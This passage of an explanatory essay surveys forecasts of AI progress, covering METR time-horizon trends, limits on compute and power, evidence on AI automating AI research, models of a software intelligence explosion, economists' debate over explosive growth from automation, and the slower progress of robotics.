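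The S-shaped formula produces these collapses, which look like a sudden acceleration, even when capability rises steadily. A system's score stays close to zero while its capability is far below the test's difficulty, then climbs quickly as it approaches that level. Ho and colleagues also suspected that they had overestimated the difficulty of new tests, because few systems had yet scored well on them.

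### Extending the trend to 2030

The doubling times give very different forecasts. The table starts from Opus 4.6's 12 hours in early February 2026, runs to 1 January 2030 and counts 2,000 hours as a working year.

| Doubling time | Data since | Growth each year | 50% horizon at the start of 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 196 days | 2019 | 3.6-fold | 1,900 hours, just under a working year |
| 131 days | 2023 | 7-fold | 23,000 hours, about 11 working years |
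| 89 days | 2024 | 17-fold | 800,000 hours, about 400 working years |

After less than four years of extrapolation, the slowest and fastest cases differ by a factor of more than 400. Uncertainty about the starting point matters far less. Using the 7-hour figure from METR's private tasks would delay every date by about two months on the 89-day trend and about five months on the 196-day trend.

Farmer and Lafond's results favor using the longer record. Their forecasts improved as they used more years of data, up to the 16 they tested. By their simple formula, the expected squared error of a four-year forecast is about twice as large with two years of data as with seven. But this assumes the trend hasn't changed, and there is evidence that it did in 2024. Recent extrapolations have also been too low. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* describes a forecast, based on data up to April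 2026, that systems would handle seven-minute tasks without writing out their reasoning by 2028. Astra had passed that level by September 2026.

METR's present tasks can't show which trend is right. By October 2026, the trend that doubles every 196 days implied a horizon of about 28 hours and the one that doubles every 89 days implied about 77, and METR doesn't consider its measurements reliable at either length. Longer horizons are even harder to measure, because METR counts a task as long only if it is a single piece of work that people can't simply divide among themselves, and nobody can time one person on a task that takes 400 years.

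### Whether compute, money and power can keep growing

METR sees no slowdown in its data, and found that an exponential curve fitted the time horizons up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola. But a curve that will later level off also looks exponential in its early part. METR doesn't fit such a curve because small differences in the data would produce very different ceilings. An argument for a slowdown therefore has to be based on what drives the trend.

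Genewein and colleagues break their estimate of tenfold yearly growth in effective computing power into three parts. Computing power per dollar has grown about 1.5-fold a year for six decades, and investment in AI hardware has grown about 2.5-fold a year for one decade. Better algorithms have cut the computation needed for a given result to about a third each year. Investment has the clearest limit, because at 2.5-fold growth a year, spending that began at a thousandth of world output would exceed world output within eight years.

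Electricity supply poses the same problem. If the energy efficiency of chips improves as fast as their price falls, power use would grow as fast as investment, and a one-gigawatt data centre would need about 9,500 gigawatts after ten years, more than twice the current average output of all the world's power stations. Growth is much less constrained in the short run. At the present pace, a thousandfold increase in effective computing power takes three years and about 16 times today's spending. Genewein and colleagues think growth could continue without major obstacles until at least 2030, but they consider it equally possible that the current approach will reach its natural limits by then.

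One reply is that chips and algorithms would keep improving after investment levelled off. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing cost of a given AI task would still fall at least fourfold a year, so a job costing $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 or less in six years. Cheaper use of existing abilities could matter a great deal to the economy, but the estimate doesn't show how quickly new abilities would appear.

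Ho and colleagues' figures bear more directly on new abilities. They estimate that if the computing power used for training were held fixed, better algorithms would add about 0.3 units of capability a year, a little over half the frontier's average of 0.55. They also found that capability tracks METR's horizons closely. By their conversion, 0.3 units a year would double the horizon about every seven and a half months, slightly slower than METR's long-run doubling time of 196 days. On this estimate, progress would continue after a freeze in computing power, but without the recent speed-up.

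The estimate is fragile because it rests on three families of Meta's LLaMA models and has a wide range. Algorithms contribute between 0.1 and 0.5 units a year, which corresponds to doubling times from nearly two years down to four and a half months. Computing power and algorithms have also improved together, so past data doesn't show how quickly algorithms would improve if computing power stopped growing. Researchers need computing power to test new algorithms, so a freeze could slow algorithmic progress too. AI systems that took over much of the research might make up for that, but only if research depends more on the supply of researchers than on the supply of chips.

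## AI that speeds up AI research

Spending on chips and electricity can't keep growing at its present pace for long, so forecasts of continued or faster progress often assume that AI will take over AI research. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) credits the British mathematician I. J. Good with introducing this idea. In 1965, Good argued that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, a machine that surpassed people at every intellectual activity could design better machines than people can, and "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'".

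Good's conclusion follows only if each better machine adds more to research than the next improvement requires. Most inventions that help their own makers don't do this. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, gives the example of the Xerox 914, the first successful plain-paper copier. From 1959 it saved researchers trips to the library and let Xerox's own engineers work a little faster on the next copier, but this feedback loop died out almost at once.

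People use "recursive self-improvement" to mean several different things, according to a note that two economists published through METR (2026). Some apply it to any feedback from AI to AI research, and others only to growth faster than exponential or to AI that builds its successor without human help. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, the same two economists and seven co-authors (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) instead ask whether AI progress could become a "self-sustaining acceleration", which would continue even if the number of human researchers and the computing power for training stopped growing.

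### How much AI research AI already does

AI companies publish figures on how much of their research AI does, but they choose the definitions and collect the data themselves. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic said that its Claude models "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. People still supervised this work, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings.

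That figure measures who leads the work, not how much faster the research goes. If the 26% is a share of working time and the remaining work takes as long as before, research would go only about 35% faster even if Claude did its part instantly.

The same month, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that it had built an "automated research intern". It defines this as a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People direct the system and set the research priorities. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026), more than half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours still needed human intervention.

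Other figures come closer to measuring speed. Anthropic's staff estimated in an April 2026 survey that Claude made them about four times as productive, which Cunningham and colleagues think is very likely too high. Technical workers in a METR survey estimated their own gain at 1.4-fold to twofold. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the lines of code each engineer merged per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. Lines of code measure volume, though, and code that is easier to produce may be worth less per line. Anthropic also compared Claude's research decisions with those of human researchers. Claude models released in 2025 made the better decision half the time, and by April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time.

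The technology writer Ramez Naam is sceptical, and in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (September 2026) he reads OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat. The Epoch index has also risen at a roughly steady pace since it sped up in 2024. This is good evidence that AI assistance had not transformed the pace of progress by September 2026. It is weaker evidence about the following year, because most of the rise in Anthropic's figure happened between February and August, and new models take months to build.

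### Two papers that the original authors rejected

The best independent evidence on whether AI can carry out a whole research project comes from *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026). The study used the central questions of two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One paper was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when new data differs from what a model for tables was built to handle. Neither paper was public, so an AI system could not have found the answers in its training data or on the web.

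The researchers gave each question to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8, with six days, $3,000 of model credit and access to specialised chips. The original authors then graded the agents' papers as if they were reviewing for the conference. The two papers scored 2 and 1 on a scale of 1 to 6, both clear rejections.

The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired broken computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. They failed on judgement, although nine of the 11 collaborators who made a prediction beforehand had expected them to get stuck in errors they couldn't fix. The agents started with ideas much like those of the human authors but abandoned the most ambitious ones within ten hours after small, weak tests. One had planned about 42 hours of exploration and stopped after five. Both finished with more than half of their credit unspent.

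The agents also handled criticism badly. Across fifteen rounds of revision, an AI reviewer never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the problems that the human experts later found. The agents added caveats to their claims when they should have changed the research.

The study covers only two papers, and the graders knew that AI had written them. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, they saw nearly all the same failures, but they did not test the stronger models released since. They also don't know how much progress in AI depends on open-ended questions like these. AI systems already do very well when a computer can score each attempt, and agents have beaten human experts at speeding up the training of small language models. Genewein and colleagues note that most gains in algorithms have come from many small changes, with few breakthroughs.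 If so, agents could speed up AI research a great deal before they can write a good paper.

### The condition for a runaway loop

Suppose AI does become able to do all the research. Let E be the total effort ever spent on AI software, and let A be the software's efficiency, or how much a given amount of computing power achieves. The returns to research, r, are the number of doublings of A that come from one doubling of E:

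A = E^r

If the number of chips stays fixed, software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many AI researchers. The effort added each year is therefore proportional to A:

dE/dt = c · E^r

where c is a constant. This is the feedback equation for population growth, with r in place of 1 + k. Each doubling of E takes twice as much work as the last, but the AI workforce is 2^r times as large, so it takes 2/2^r, or 2^(1−r), times as long.

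If r is 1.2, each doubling takes 0.87 times as long as the one before, and progress speeds up; if r is 0.8, each takes 1.15 times as long, and progress slows down. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill (2025), treats r = 1 as the dividing line between the two cases. The table assumes the first doubling takes a year.

| r | Length of each doubling relative to the last | Time for 5 doublings of effort | Time for 10 doublings |
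|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.15 | 6.7 years | 20 years |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 5 years | 10 years |
| 1.2 | 0.87 | 3.9 years | 5.8 years |

With r = 1.2, the formula reaches infinity after 7.7 years. The three cases differ much less in the first few years, and even r = 0.8 gives a 32-fold increase in effort within seven years. If AI researchers arrived in large numbers, even a loop that was bound to fade could first produce several years of very fast progress.

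In the general formula for discoveries, r is λ/β, where λ accounts for duplicated work and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. With λ set to 1, Bloom and colleagues' estimates give an r of about 0.3 for the American economy and about 5 for computer chips. Chips are far above the threshold, but their progress never became self-accelerating, because people did the research and better chips didn't create more researchers. AI would be different only to the extent that it replaces those researchers.

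### Estimates of the returns

When efficiency and research effort both grow at steady rates, r is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Cunningham and colleagues take r to be about 1, because efficiency has roughly tripled each year and so have the numbers of researchers and chips. That puts AI software almost exactly on the dividing line, but estimates of how fast efficiency improves vary widely. The table shows the r each estimate implies if research effort triples every year. The sixfold estimate comes from Genewein and colleagues' review, and the others come from Cunningham and colleagues.

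| What the estimate covers | Yearly gain in efficiency | Implied r |
|---|---|---|
| Initial training of small models | 1.5-fold | 0.4 |
| Initial training of the largest models | 2.5-fold | 0.8 |
| Initial training, the usual estimate | 3-fold | 1.0 |
| All stages of development | 3.5-fold | 1.1 |
| Progress across many benchmarks | 6-fold | 1.6 |
| All stages, a 2026 estimate | 10-fold | 2.1 |

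The growth of research effort is uncertain too. Estimates of staff growth at the leading laboratories range from twofold to threefold a year. If effort doubled each year while efficiency tripled, r would be 1.6. But OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power going to AI coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. If research effort is now growing much faster than before and efficiency isn't, r is lower than the table implies.

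MacAskill and Moorhouse cite earlier studies of various kinds of software, which generally found that doubling research effort more than doubled performance. They put the chance of an accelerating software loop at roughly even. The estimates in the table don't justify much more confidence in either direction.

### Scarce computing power and slow steps

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* notes that sceptics of such an explosion often focus on hardware limits. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90% of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to the final training of its released models. A laboratory that added a million AI researchers but no chips might therefore only lengthen its queue for experiments.

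The condition above can be adjusted to allow for this. Suppose that doubling the workforce without adding chips multiplies research effort by 2^s, where s is below 1. Each doubling of effort then takes 2^(1−s·r) times as long as the last, so progress speeds up only if r exceeds 1/s. Cunningham and colleagues show that if a laboratory spends its money efficiently, s equals the workforce's share of its research budget. By one estimate, salaries make up about a third of the cost of developing a model. If s is a third, r has to exceed 3, which is higher than any value in the table.

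This is a serious objection, but s need not stay at a third. It would rise if AI researchers could make up for scarce chips by designing better experiments, and fall towards zero if every new idea needed its own large test. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect s to rise, since it would be worth spending the equivalent of millions of years of research labour on getting the most from each experiment. Whitfill and a co-author tried to estimate how easily labour can replace computing power, but their results were inconclusive. As an easy first step, Cunningham and colleagues suggest asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the staff, twice the computing power, or both.

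Some improvements also work only at large scale. The table shows faster progress for the largest models than for small ones, which suggests that part of the gain from new algorithms depends on more chips. If so, AI researchers might discover years' worth of better algorithms but have to wait for the hardware to use them.

A loop can also stall because AI speeds up only part of the work. Suppose training a model consists of two processes that cost the same, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI makes that process a thousand times cheaper, the total cost falls by only about half. Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts", in which progress takes off and then slows until AI can improve the remaining part.

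Each turn of the loop also takes time, because someone has to train and test the new system before it can help with the next one. Forethought shows that growth can reach infinity only if this time shrinks rapidly towards zero, which it considers highly unlikely. But growth can be extremely fast even if the time stays fixed. Suppose a system's capability starts at 1, each turn takes six months, and each turn adds the square of the current capability. Capability then grows from 1 to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and, after two and a half years, about 3.3 million. A continuous formula with the same numbers would reach infinity after six months.

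Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* argues that friction will matter much more than this. It expects laboratories to duplicate more work as they add agents and computing power, so that in hindsight AI progress will look closer to linear than exponential. This implies that λ is low for AI researchers. Kirgis and colleagues' study, in which agents used their time poorly, gives that some support, but nobody has yet measured λ for a large AI workforce.

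### Whether the loop is strong enough now

Cunningham and colleagues combined these effects into one test. Progress sustains its own acceleration if the product of three numbers exceeds 1:

r × (gain in research effort from better AI) × (gain in AI capability from better algorithms)

They set r to 1 and measure capability on the Epoch index. From the relationship between computing power and index scores, they estimate that doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points. For the loop to sustain itself, those points must roughly double research effort, which is about 15% more effort per point.

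They estimate the actual gain at 9% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers any faster. If AI has since made Anthropic's researchers four times as productive, as the staff survey suggested, their productivity has grown 9% per point, compounded. At that rate, doubling the efficiency of algorithms raises research effort by only about half. They conclude that the feedback is "not currently strong enough" for a self-sustaining acceleration, though it seems to be strengthening.

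The conclusion depends on uncertain numbers. If the survey overstated the gain and AI only doubled productivity, the figure falls to about 4% a point. If r is 2.1, as the most recent estimate in the table implies, the threshold falls to about 8%, which the loop already passes. Averaging over 16 points also hides any recent change. If the whole fourfold gain came over the last eight points, it would be 19% a point, which is above the threshold even with r at 1. However, a worker's productivity gain overstates the gain in research effort when much of the research is running experiments.

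The calculation is very rough by its authors' own account, and the METR note doesn't rule out "an extended and rapid acceleration". The calculation is most useful for showing what to measure. The weakest data are on how much each improvement in AI adds to research, and the laboratories could reduce that uncertainty by publishing how they divide their budgets between staff, experiments and running AI systems as researchers.

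Even a self-sustaining loop might improve only some abilities. Cunningham and colleagues think that near-term acceleration is more likely in "narrow" capabilities, in work such as software and mathematics where a computer can check the answer. Recent results fit this expectation. Genewein and colleagues list, among other feats, a single batch of hundreds of mathematical manuscripts from OpenAI, many with proofs that a computer can check. Such progress could be impressive and still do little for drug trials or factories.

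### A century of progress in a decade

MacAskill and Moorhouse's larger claim, made in March 2025, is that AI able to replace human researchers would probably bring a century's worth of technological progress in under a decade. They measure progress by total factor productivity, which rises about 3.5-fold in a century if it grows 1.25% a year. The same rise in ten years would take growth of about 13% a year. If the century after 1925 had been compressed into ten years, the first atomic bomb test would have come about 200 days after the discovery of nuclear fission.

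Their case starts from the growth of AI research effort, which they define as the number of remote human researchers needed to make the same contribution. They estimated that effective computing power for training was growing more than tenfold a year, and they assume that the cost of running a model of fixed ability falls about as fast. Computing power for running models was growing about 2.5-fold a year. Multiplying ten by 2.5 gives 25 times as many AI researchers each year, whereas the number of human researchers grows by at most 4% a year.

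They don't assume that this pace will last. They think AI's total contribution to research will probably match that of people by 2045, and their scenarios cover the ten years after that point.

| Growth each year | Conservative | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power for training | none | 2-fold |
| Efficiency of algorithms | 2.5-fold | 5-fold |
| Computing power for running AI | 2-fold | 2.5-fold |
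| AI research effort | 5-fold | 25-fold |
| AI research effort over the decade | 10 million-fold | 100 trillion-fold |

The conservative scenario assumes that algorithms keep improving 2.5-fold a year after training power stops growing, which can't be tested with past data. It doesn't require a feedback loop in AI software. By their calculation, a century of progress in a decade requires research effort to grow about 600-fold, and even the conservative scenario exceeds that by a factor of more than 10,000.

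The hardest step is from more thinking to more technology, because so much research depends on physical experiments. MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that overall progress is an average, so rapid advances in mathematics, computing and simulation could make up for slow progress in particle physics or medicine. They also expect AI to design far better experiments and to find new results in existing data. The reply about averages is weaker than it looks because, as they acknowledge, a field that becomes very productive can shrink as a share of the economy, and its progress then counts for less in the total.

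They also add physical inputs to their formula, giving thinking a weight of 0.7 because about 70% of American research spending goes on labour. If laboratories and equipment didn't grow at all, the conservative scenario would still produce about 170 years of progress in the decade, down from more than 300 without this limit. But this version of the formula assumes that enough extra thinking can always make up for missing equipment.

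In a footnote they credit to the economist Phil Trammell, they drop that assumption. Some research has to happen in sequence, so growth might rise only with the logarithm of research effort, with each tenfold increase in effort adding the same amount to the growth rate. Under this formula, productivity growth in the conservative scenario rises from 1.5% to 19.6% a year. They concede that their case then "no longer seems clear", especially if ideas also get harder to find.

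The footnote's result is less favourable than it first appears, because growth reaches 19.6% only at the end of the ten years. If effort rises steadily, growth averages about 10.6% a year and the decade brings about 70 years of progress, even if ideas don't get harder to find. The same ten-million-fold increase in AI research effort therefore gives anywhere from 70 to more than 300 years of progress, depending on how far thinking can replace experiments and equipment. Even 70 years of progress in a decade is seven times the steady pace of the past.

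## From automated work to faster economic growth

Technology raises output only when people or machines use it, so seventy years of technological progress in a decade would not necessarily bring seventy years of economic growth. Economists therefore ask how fast the economy would grow if machines could do most jobs. Davidson's report and a later review, *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023), both examine the objections and conclude that growth above 30% a year is plausible.

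### Workers that an economy can build

A richer economy invests more in machines and buildings, but it no longer raises more children. If AI systems and robots could do every job, investment would also buy workers, and the old loop between output and the number of inventors would start again. Suppose that output is

Y = A · K^d

where K is everything that investment can buy and d measures how strongly output responds to it. A is the level of technology, which doubles r times for each doubling of research effort. Doubling both K and research effort then multiplies output by 2^(r+d). If r + d is above 1, output more than doubles, which pays for a still larger expansion, and growth accelerates. If the sum is below 1, the loop fades.

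Erdil and Besiroglu take r to be about 0.32, based on the work of Bloom and colleagues, so d must exceed 0.68. Economists often estimate d from capital's share of income, which was 42% in the United States in 2023 according to *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026). That makes r + d equal to 0.74, well short of 1. If machines could also do the workers' jobs, d would be about 1, since a copy of a factory with a copy of its workforce should make as much as the original. Doubling everything would then multiply output by 2.5.

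This result requires that AI replace people in research as well as in production, and that no fixed input, such as land, matters much. Davidson notes that in many models it is enough for some number of machines, perhaps a very large one, to be able to replace any given worker.

The formula implies that growth would accelerate, but not necessarily quickly. With r at 0.32 and d at 1, each doubling of K raises the growth rate by only a quarter. An economy growing at 3% a year would need more than a century to reach 30%. Explosive growth within a few decades therefore depends on a large initial jump, which depends on how cheaply the economy can build AI workers.

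Davidson also argues that constant growth is the hardest pattern for economists to explain. In most models it requires one parameter to take an exact value, and with any other value growth either keeps accelerating or slows toward zero. This made him more inclined to see the steady growth since 1870 as temporary.

### The price of an AI worker

Erdil and Besiroglu show that growth could become explosive even if technology stood still. Their model combines workers, human or artificial, with ordinary capital, and growth exceeds 30% a year if

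c ≤ s^(10/7) × $150,000

where c is the cost of an AI system that does one person's work and s is the share of output that the economy invests. At an investment share of 20%, which is ordinary for a Western country, c must be no more than about $15,000.

Their estimate of c is $15,000. It assumes that AI software needs as much computation as the human brain, which they put at 10^15 operations a second, and uses 2023 chip prices. Some estimates of the brain's computation are ten times higher, and if those are right, the economy would have to invest its entire output. But the price of computation was halving about every two and a half years, and at that rate it would fall tenfold in about eight years.

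The estimate leaves out the cost of robot bodies. An industrial welding robot cost around $100,000, and if every AI worker needed one, the economy would have to invest more than 80% of its output. Erdil and Besiroglu admit that they can't predict how far robot prices will fall and that heavy demand could raise chip prices, and they don't strongly endorse the result.

### Why slow tasks limit the whole

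The main reply comes from the economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones, who modeled AI as the latest stage in a long process in which machines take over one task after another. In their model, growth can explode if AI automates all the work of making goods and finding ideas, but a few essential tasks that are hard to automate can limit growth across the whole economy.

Suppose that half of an economy's tasks are of one kind and half of another, and that output is

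Y = 1 / (0.5/A + 0.5/B)

where A and B now stand for the amount of each kind of work done. If both are 1, output is 1. If AI raises A to 10, output rises to 1.8, and if it raises A to 1,000, output is just under 2. However large A becomes, output can never exceed 2, because the term 0.5/B stays where it was. If AI automates 90% of the tasks, the limit is 10.

The formula assumes an elasticity of substitution of 0.5. This elasticity measures how well extra output from some tasks can make up for a shortage of others. If it is below 1, every task is essential, but if it is 1 or above, unlimited output from a single task would make total output unlimited. Jones and Tonetti, who call the slow tasks "weak links", derive the limit for any elasticity. The table applies their formula to different shares of the economy, measured by cost.

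| Share of the economy that AI automates without limit | Elasticity 0.3 | Elasticity 0.5 | Elasticity 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% (roughly all software) | 1.01 times | 1.02 times | 1.06 times |
| One third (roughly all cognitive work) | 1.2 times | 1.5 times | 3.4 times |
| Half | 1.3 times | 2 times | 8 times |
| 90% | 2.7 times | 10 times | 1,000 times |

Research has slow tasks too. Jones points out that computers invert matrices at great speed, but people still decide which matrix to invert.

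Erdil and Besiroglu use the same kind of formula and get a far larger gain, because they assume all the freed workers and equipment move to the remaining tasks. With an elasticity of 0.5 and 90% of tasks automated, output rises 100-fold. Ten times as many people work on each remaining task, which multiplies the tenfold limit by ten. A 100-fold rise over ten years is growth of 58% a year, and growth stays above 30% a year as long as the rise takes no more than about 17 years.

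Both calculations are extreme. Some freed workers would move to other jobs, but programmers can't all become electricians or nurses within a few years, and the hundredth nurse on a ward adds less than the tenth. Erdil and Besiroglu also assume unlimited AI labour on the automated tasks, though they estimate that the world's computing hardware in 2023 could have run at most 100 million simulated workers.

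Researchers also disagree about which elasticity to use. Erdil and Besiroglu rely on estimates of 0.45 to 0.87 for substitution between capital and labour in the American economy. Jones and Tonetti use 0.3 for substitution between tasks, and explain that the two numbers measure different things. When wages rise, firms automate more tasks, so capital can replace labour fairly easily even if no task can substitute for another. This is a good reason to prefer a figure below Erdil and Besiroglu's range, but the exact value of 0.3 is uncertain.

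### When the automated share keeps rising

The limits in the table apply to a fixed set of automated tasks. If AI keeps automating more tasks, the limit rises. With an elasticity of 0.5, automating half of the remaining tasks every decade doubles the limit every decade, which allows growth of about 7% a year as long as the process continues. Davidson reaches the same conclusion from the model of Aghion, Jones and Jones, in which automating a fixed set of tasks raises growth only temporarily.

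If AI instead takes over one more percentage point of all tasks each year, most of the increase in the limit comes in the last few years. The limit rises 2% in the year after the automated share reaches 50% and 11% in the year after it reaches 90%. Its growth passes 30% a year only when 4% of the tasks are left. An economy on this path could grow at an ordinary pace for decades before growth exploded, provided that none of the last tasks proved impossible to automate.

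Jones and Tonetti built a fuller model, in which automation and the search for new ideas speed each other up. They estimate that in American business since 1950, machines' productivity at their tasks has grown at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people's productivity at theirs. They also estimate that if no more tasks had been automated after 1950, 87% of later growth in total factor productivity would not have happened. They then simulated two futures.

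| | Machines improve as in business as a whole | Machines improve as in the computer industry |
|---|---|---|
| Machines' yearly lead over people | 3.6 points | 9.5 points |
| Growth at the start | 2.0% | 4.2% |
| Growth later | 2.5% in 2075 | 6.1% in 2030, 9.6% in 2040 |
| If AI eventually automates every task | explosion far in the future | infinite income before 2060 |
| If 3% of tasks always need people | growth eventually falls to a low rate | growth eventually falls to a low rate |

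In the slower future, income per person in 2060 is only 13% above the old trend. Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), a summary of a talk the two economists gave in February, puts the explosion about two centuries away even if AI automates everything. The faster future illustrates an extreme, since its simulated economy starts out growing at about double the real trend.

These numbers come from a preliminary paper and rest on weak evidence. Jones and Tonetti had ChatGPT estimate which tasks firms had automated in each period, a step they call "heroic". If the true rate of automation was half ChatGPT's estimate, the minimum lead of machines over people falls from 3.6 points a year to 0.1. The conclusion that slow tasks delay the gains is more certain, because it holds for any elasticity well below 1.

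Critics mostly dispute the speed of automation. In *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor expects growth of at least 30% by 2040 because they think automation will come earlier than Jones assumes. The simulations assume that automation continues at the past pace of either machines in general or computers. Neither pace would be a good guide if AI learned most remaining tasks within a few years.

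### Regulation, land, experiments and human service

Erdil and Besiroglu examine nine arguments against explosive growth and judge five of them "unlikely" and four "very unlikely" to prevent it.

Governments could restrict the training of large AI systems, require human supervision in courts and hospitals, or limit the data that developers may use. Erdil and Besiroglu concede that rules have become easier to enforce, since advanced AI needs huge data centres, and that an alarming failure could lead to stricter ones. But they argue that the economic and military rewards would be too great for controls to hold, and that better algorithms will keep reducing the computing power regulators must watch for. They cite England, which from the 1780s tried to stop skilled workers and machinery from leaving the country. Smugglers got both out, and England dropped the bans in the 1840s.

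The English bans were meant to keep an industry from spreading abroad, so their failure doesn't show that a country can't restrain a technology at home. Licensing rules for doctors or lawyers could reserve some tasks for people without any global agreement. Davidson replies that one country without such barriers would be enough, though it would have to become a large part of the world economy before world output grew by 30% a year.

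Land and energy are harder to dismiss as limits on growth, because investment can't make the Earth bigger. Erdil and Besiroglu calculate that sunlight delivers about a thousand times the energy people use, and that built-up areas cover about 1.5% of habitable land. Even if output needed land in fixed proportion, the economy could grow about 67-fold before built-up areas covered all habitable land. At 30% growth a year, that would take 16 years.

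That calculation measures how much room there is to grow but not how fast anyone can build. China has sustained growth of about 10% a year, with a peak near 15%, by adopting technology that already existed. Erdil and Besiroglu think AI could help to double that peak. After the farming era began, growth sped up about 30-fold before population became a bottleneck, and from this they roughly estimate a 40% chance of meeting another bottleneck before growth speeds up tenfold. They settle on a much lower probability of such a bottleneck but call the detailed evidence ambiguous, and they accept that growth might stop accelerating before it reached 30% a year.

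The review has no separate objection about slow experiments. Its closest objection is that research may be harder than expected, which means a lower r in the formula for output. If r were 0.1 instead of 0.32, d would have to exceed 0.9. Erdil and Besiroglu admit that they have little evidence on this, but think it very unlikely to matter because their model of AI workers needs no new technology. Their argument depends on their estimate of what an AI worker costs.

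A related objection is that some tasks, such as general physical work, may take vastly more computing power and data to automate than others, which could spread the resulting growth over many decades. If output rose 10,000-fold over 80 years, it would grow about 12% a year, far beyond any precedent but not explosive. Erdil and Besiroglu call this one of the more compelling objections, but reply that studies of AI progress suggest a gap of at most 30 to 40 years between AI's first large economic effects and full automation.

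People may also prefer human carers, teachers or performers, just as they still pay to watch human chess players who would lose to a computer. Erdil and Besiroglu guess that this applies to 5% to 10% of present tasks. With an elasticity of 0.7, output could still rise by a factor of several thousand. In their pessimistic case, with 25% of tasks and an elasticity of one third, output rises eightfold. If automation were fast enough for this to happen in ten years, growth would be 23% a year, which is close to explosive. Like their other calculations, these depend on people moving freely into the human-only jobs.

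Most of these objections depend on a low elasticity, so they tend to be right or wrong together, and Erdil and Besiroglu warn against multiplying their probabilities as if they were independent. They conclude that if AI can do most or all work, explosive growth this century is about as likely as not, and that a probability below 20% would be unreasonably low. Davidson puts the probability above one third under the same condition, and above 10% after allowing for the chance that such AI never arrives.

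### What the data and economists' forecasts show

William Nordhaus tested whether the economy shows signs of an approaching singularity, and according to Davidson, his 2021 paper found none in any sector. Davidson takes this as evidence against explosive growth within about two decades, but not beyond. Jones and Tonetti's simulations show why such tests are less informative about the more distant future. In their slower scenario, the paths with full and incomplete automation look the same for 75 years. In their middle scenario, capital's share of income stays near 37% while growth speeds up, so a forecaster waiting for that share to rise would miss the acceleration.

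Economic theory doesn't narrow the range of possible growth outcomes much. According to Erdil and Besiroglu's summary, Phil Trammell and Anton Korinek's review of economic models found outcomes ranging from a moderate speed-up to infinite output in finite time. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) reports that the extreme results appear when AI automates both production and research. Trammell and Korinek's review links assumptions to outcomes but can't show which assumptions will hold.

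Karger and colleagues surveyed economists and other groups between October 2025 and February 2026 for the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*. On average, the 69 economists gave a 14% chance to a "rapid" scenario in which, by 2030, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks and robots can work in any home or factory. AI counted as capable of a task only if it could do the task as cheaply and reliably as people do today.

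Morningstar's *AI Isn't the Boom, or the Bust, Many Expect* reports that in that scenario, the median economist expected American growth of 3.3% a year by 2030 and 3.5% by 2050. AI specialists expected 3.7% and 5.3%. Without assuming any scenario, the median forecast was 2.5%. The economists' 80% range for 2050 under rapid progress was 1% to 7%, and even 7% is less than a quarter of the threshold for explosive growth. The economists cited slow adoption by firms, the years it takes to build power plants and data centres, and the lack of any precedent for double-digit growth in a rich country.

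Other published estimates vary just as widely. Karger and colleagues cite a 2025 projection from the Penn Wharton Budget Model in which AI automates work gradually and raises output by only 1.5% by 2035. They also cite a model by Korinek in which productivity grows more than 18% a year once AI can do nearly all work.

Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes the disagreement between the two camps largely to slow tasks, which economists treat as a serious constraint. The survey by Karger and colleagues supports him. Disagreement about long-run growth came mainly from different views of what very capable AI would do to the economy, and much less from different views of how fast AI would improve. The word "most" in the rapid scenario matters because the work left unautomated would limit growth. If AI automated 90% of the economy by 2050 and Jones and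 Tonetti's elasticity of 0.3 is right, reaching the 2.7-fold limit would add about four percentage points a year to growth, bringing the total to roughly 6%, near the top of the economists' range.

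## Robots and physical work

Even if AI did all cognitive work, the slow tasks that remained would limit the gain in output. Many of those tasks are physical, so forecasts of explosive growth also depend on progress in robotics, which has been much slower than progress in language models.

### Moravec's paradox

In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec wrote that it is fairly easy to make a computer play checkers or pass an intelligence test as well as an adult, but very hard to give it the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. He argued that evolution has refined sight and movement in animals over hundreds of millions of years, while abstract reasoning is a recent skill that only seems difficult because people are not very good at it.

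The gap between AI's intellectual and physical abilities was still wide in 2026. In September, GPT-6 Astra solved almost all the problems in the hardest tier of FrontierMath. That summer, Rodney Brooks wrote in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* that nobody had shown, even in a laboratory, a robot that could get around an ordinary American home with its steps and clutter. Brooks has built robots for decades, and one of the companies he founded has sold 55 million cleaning robots.

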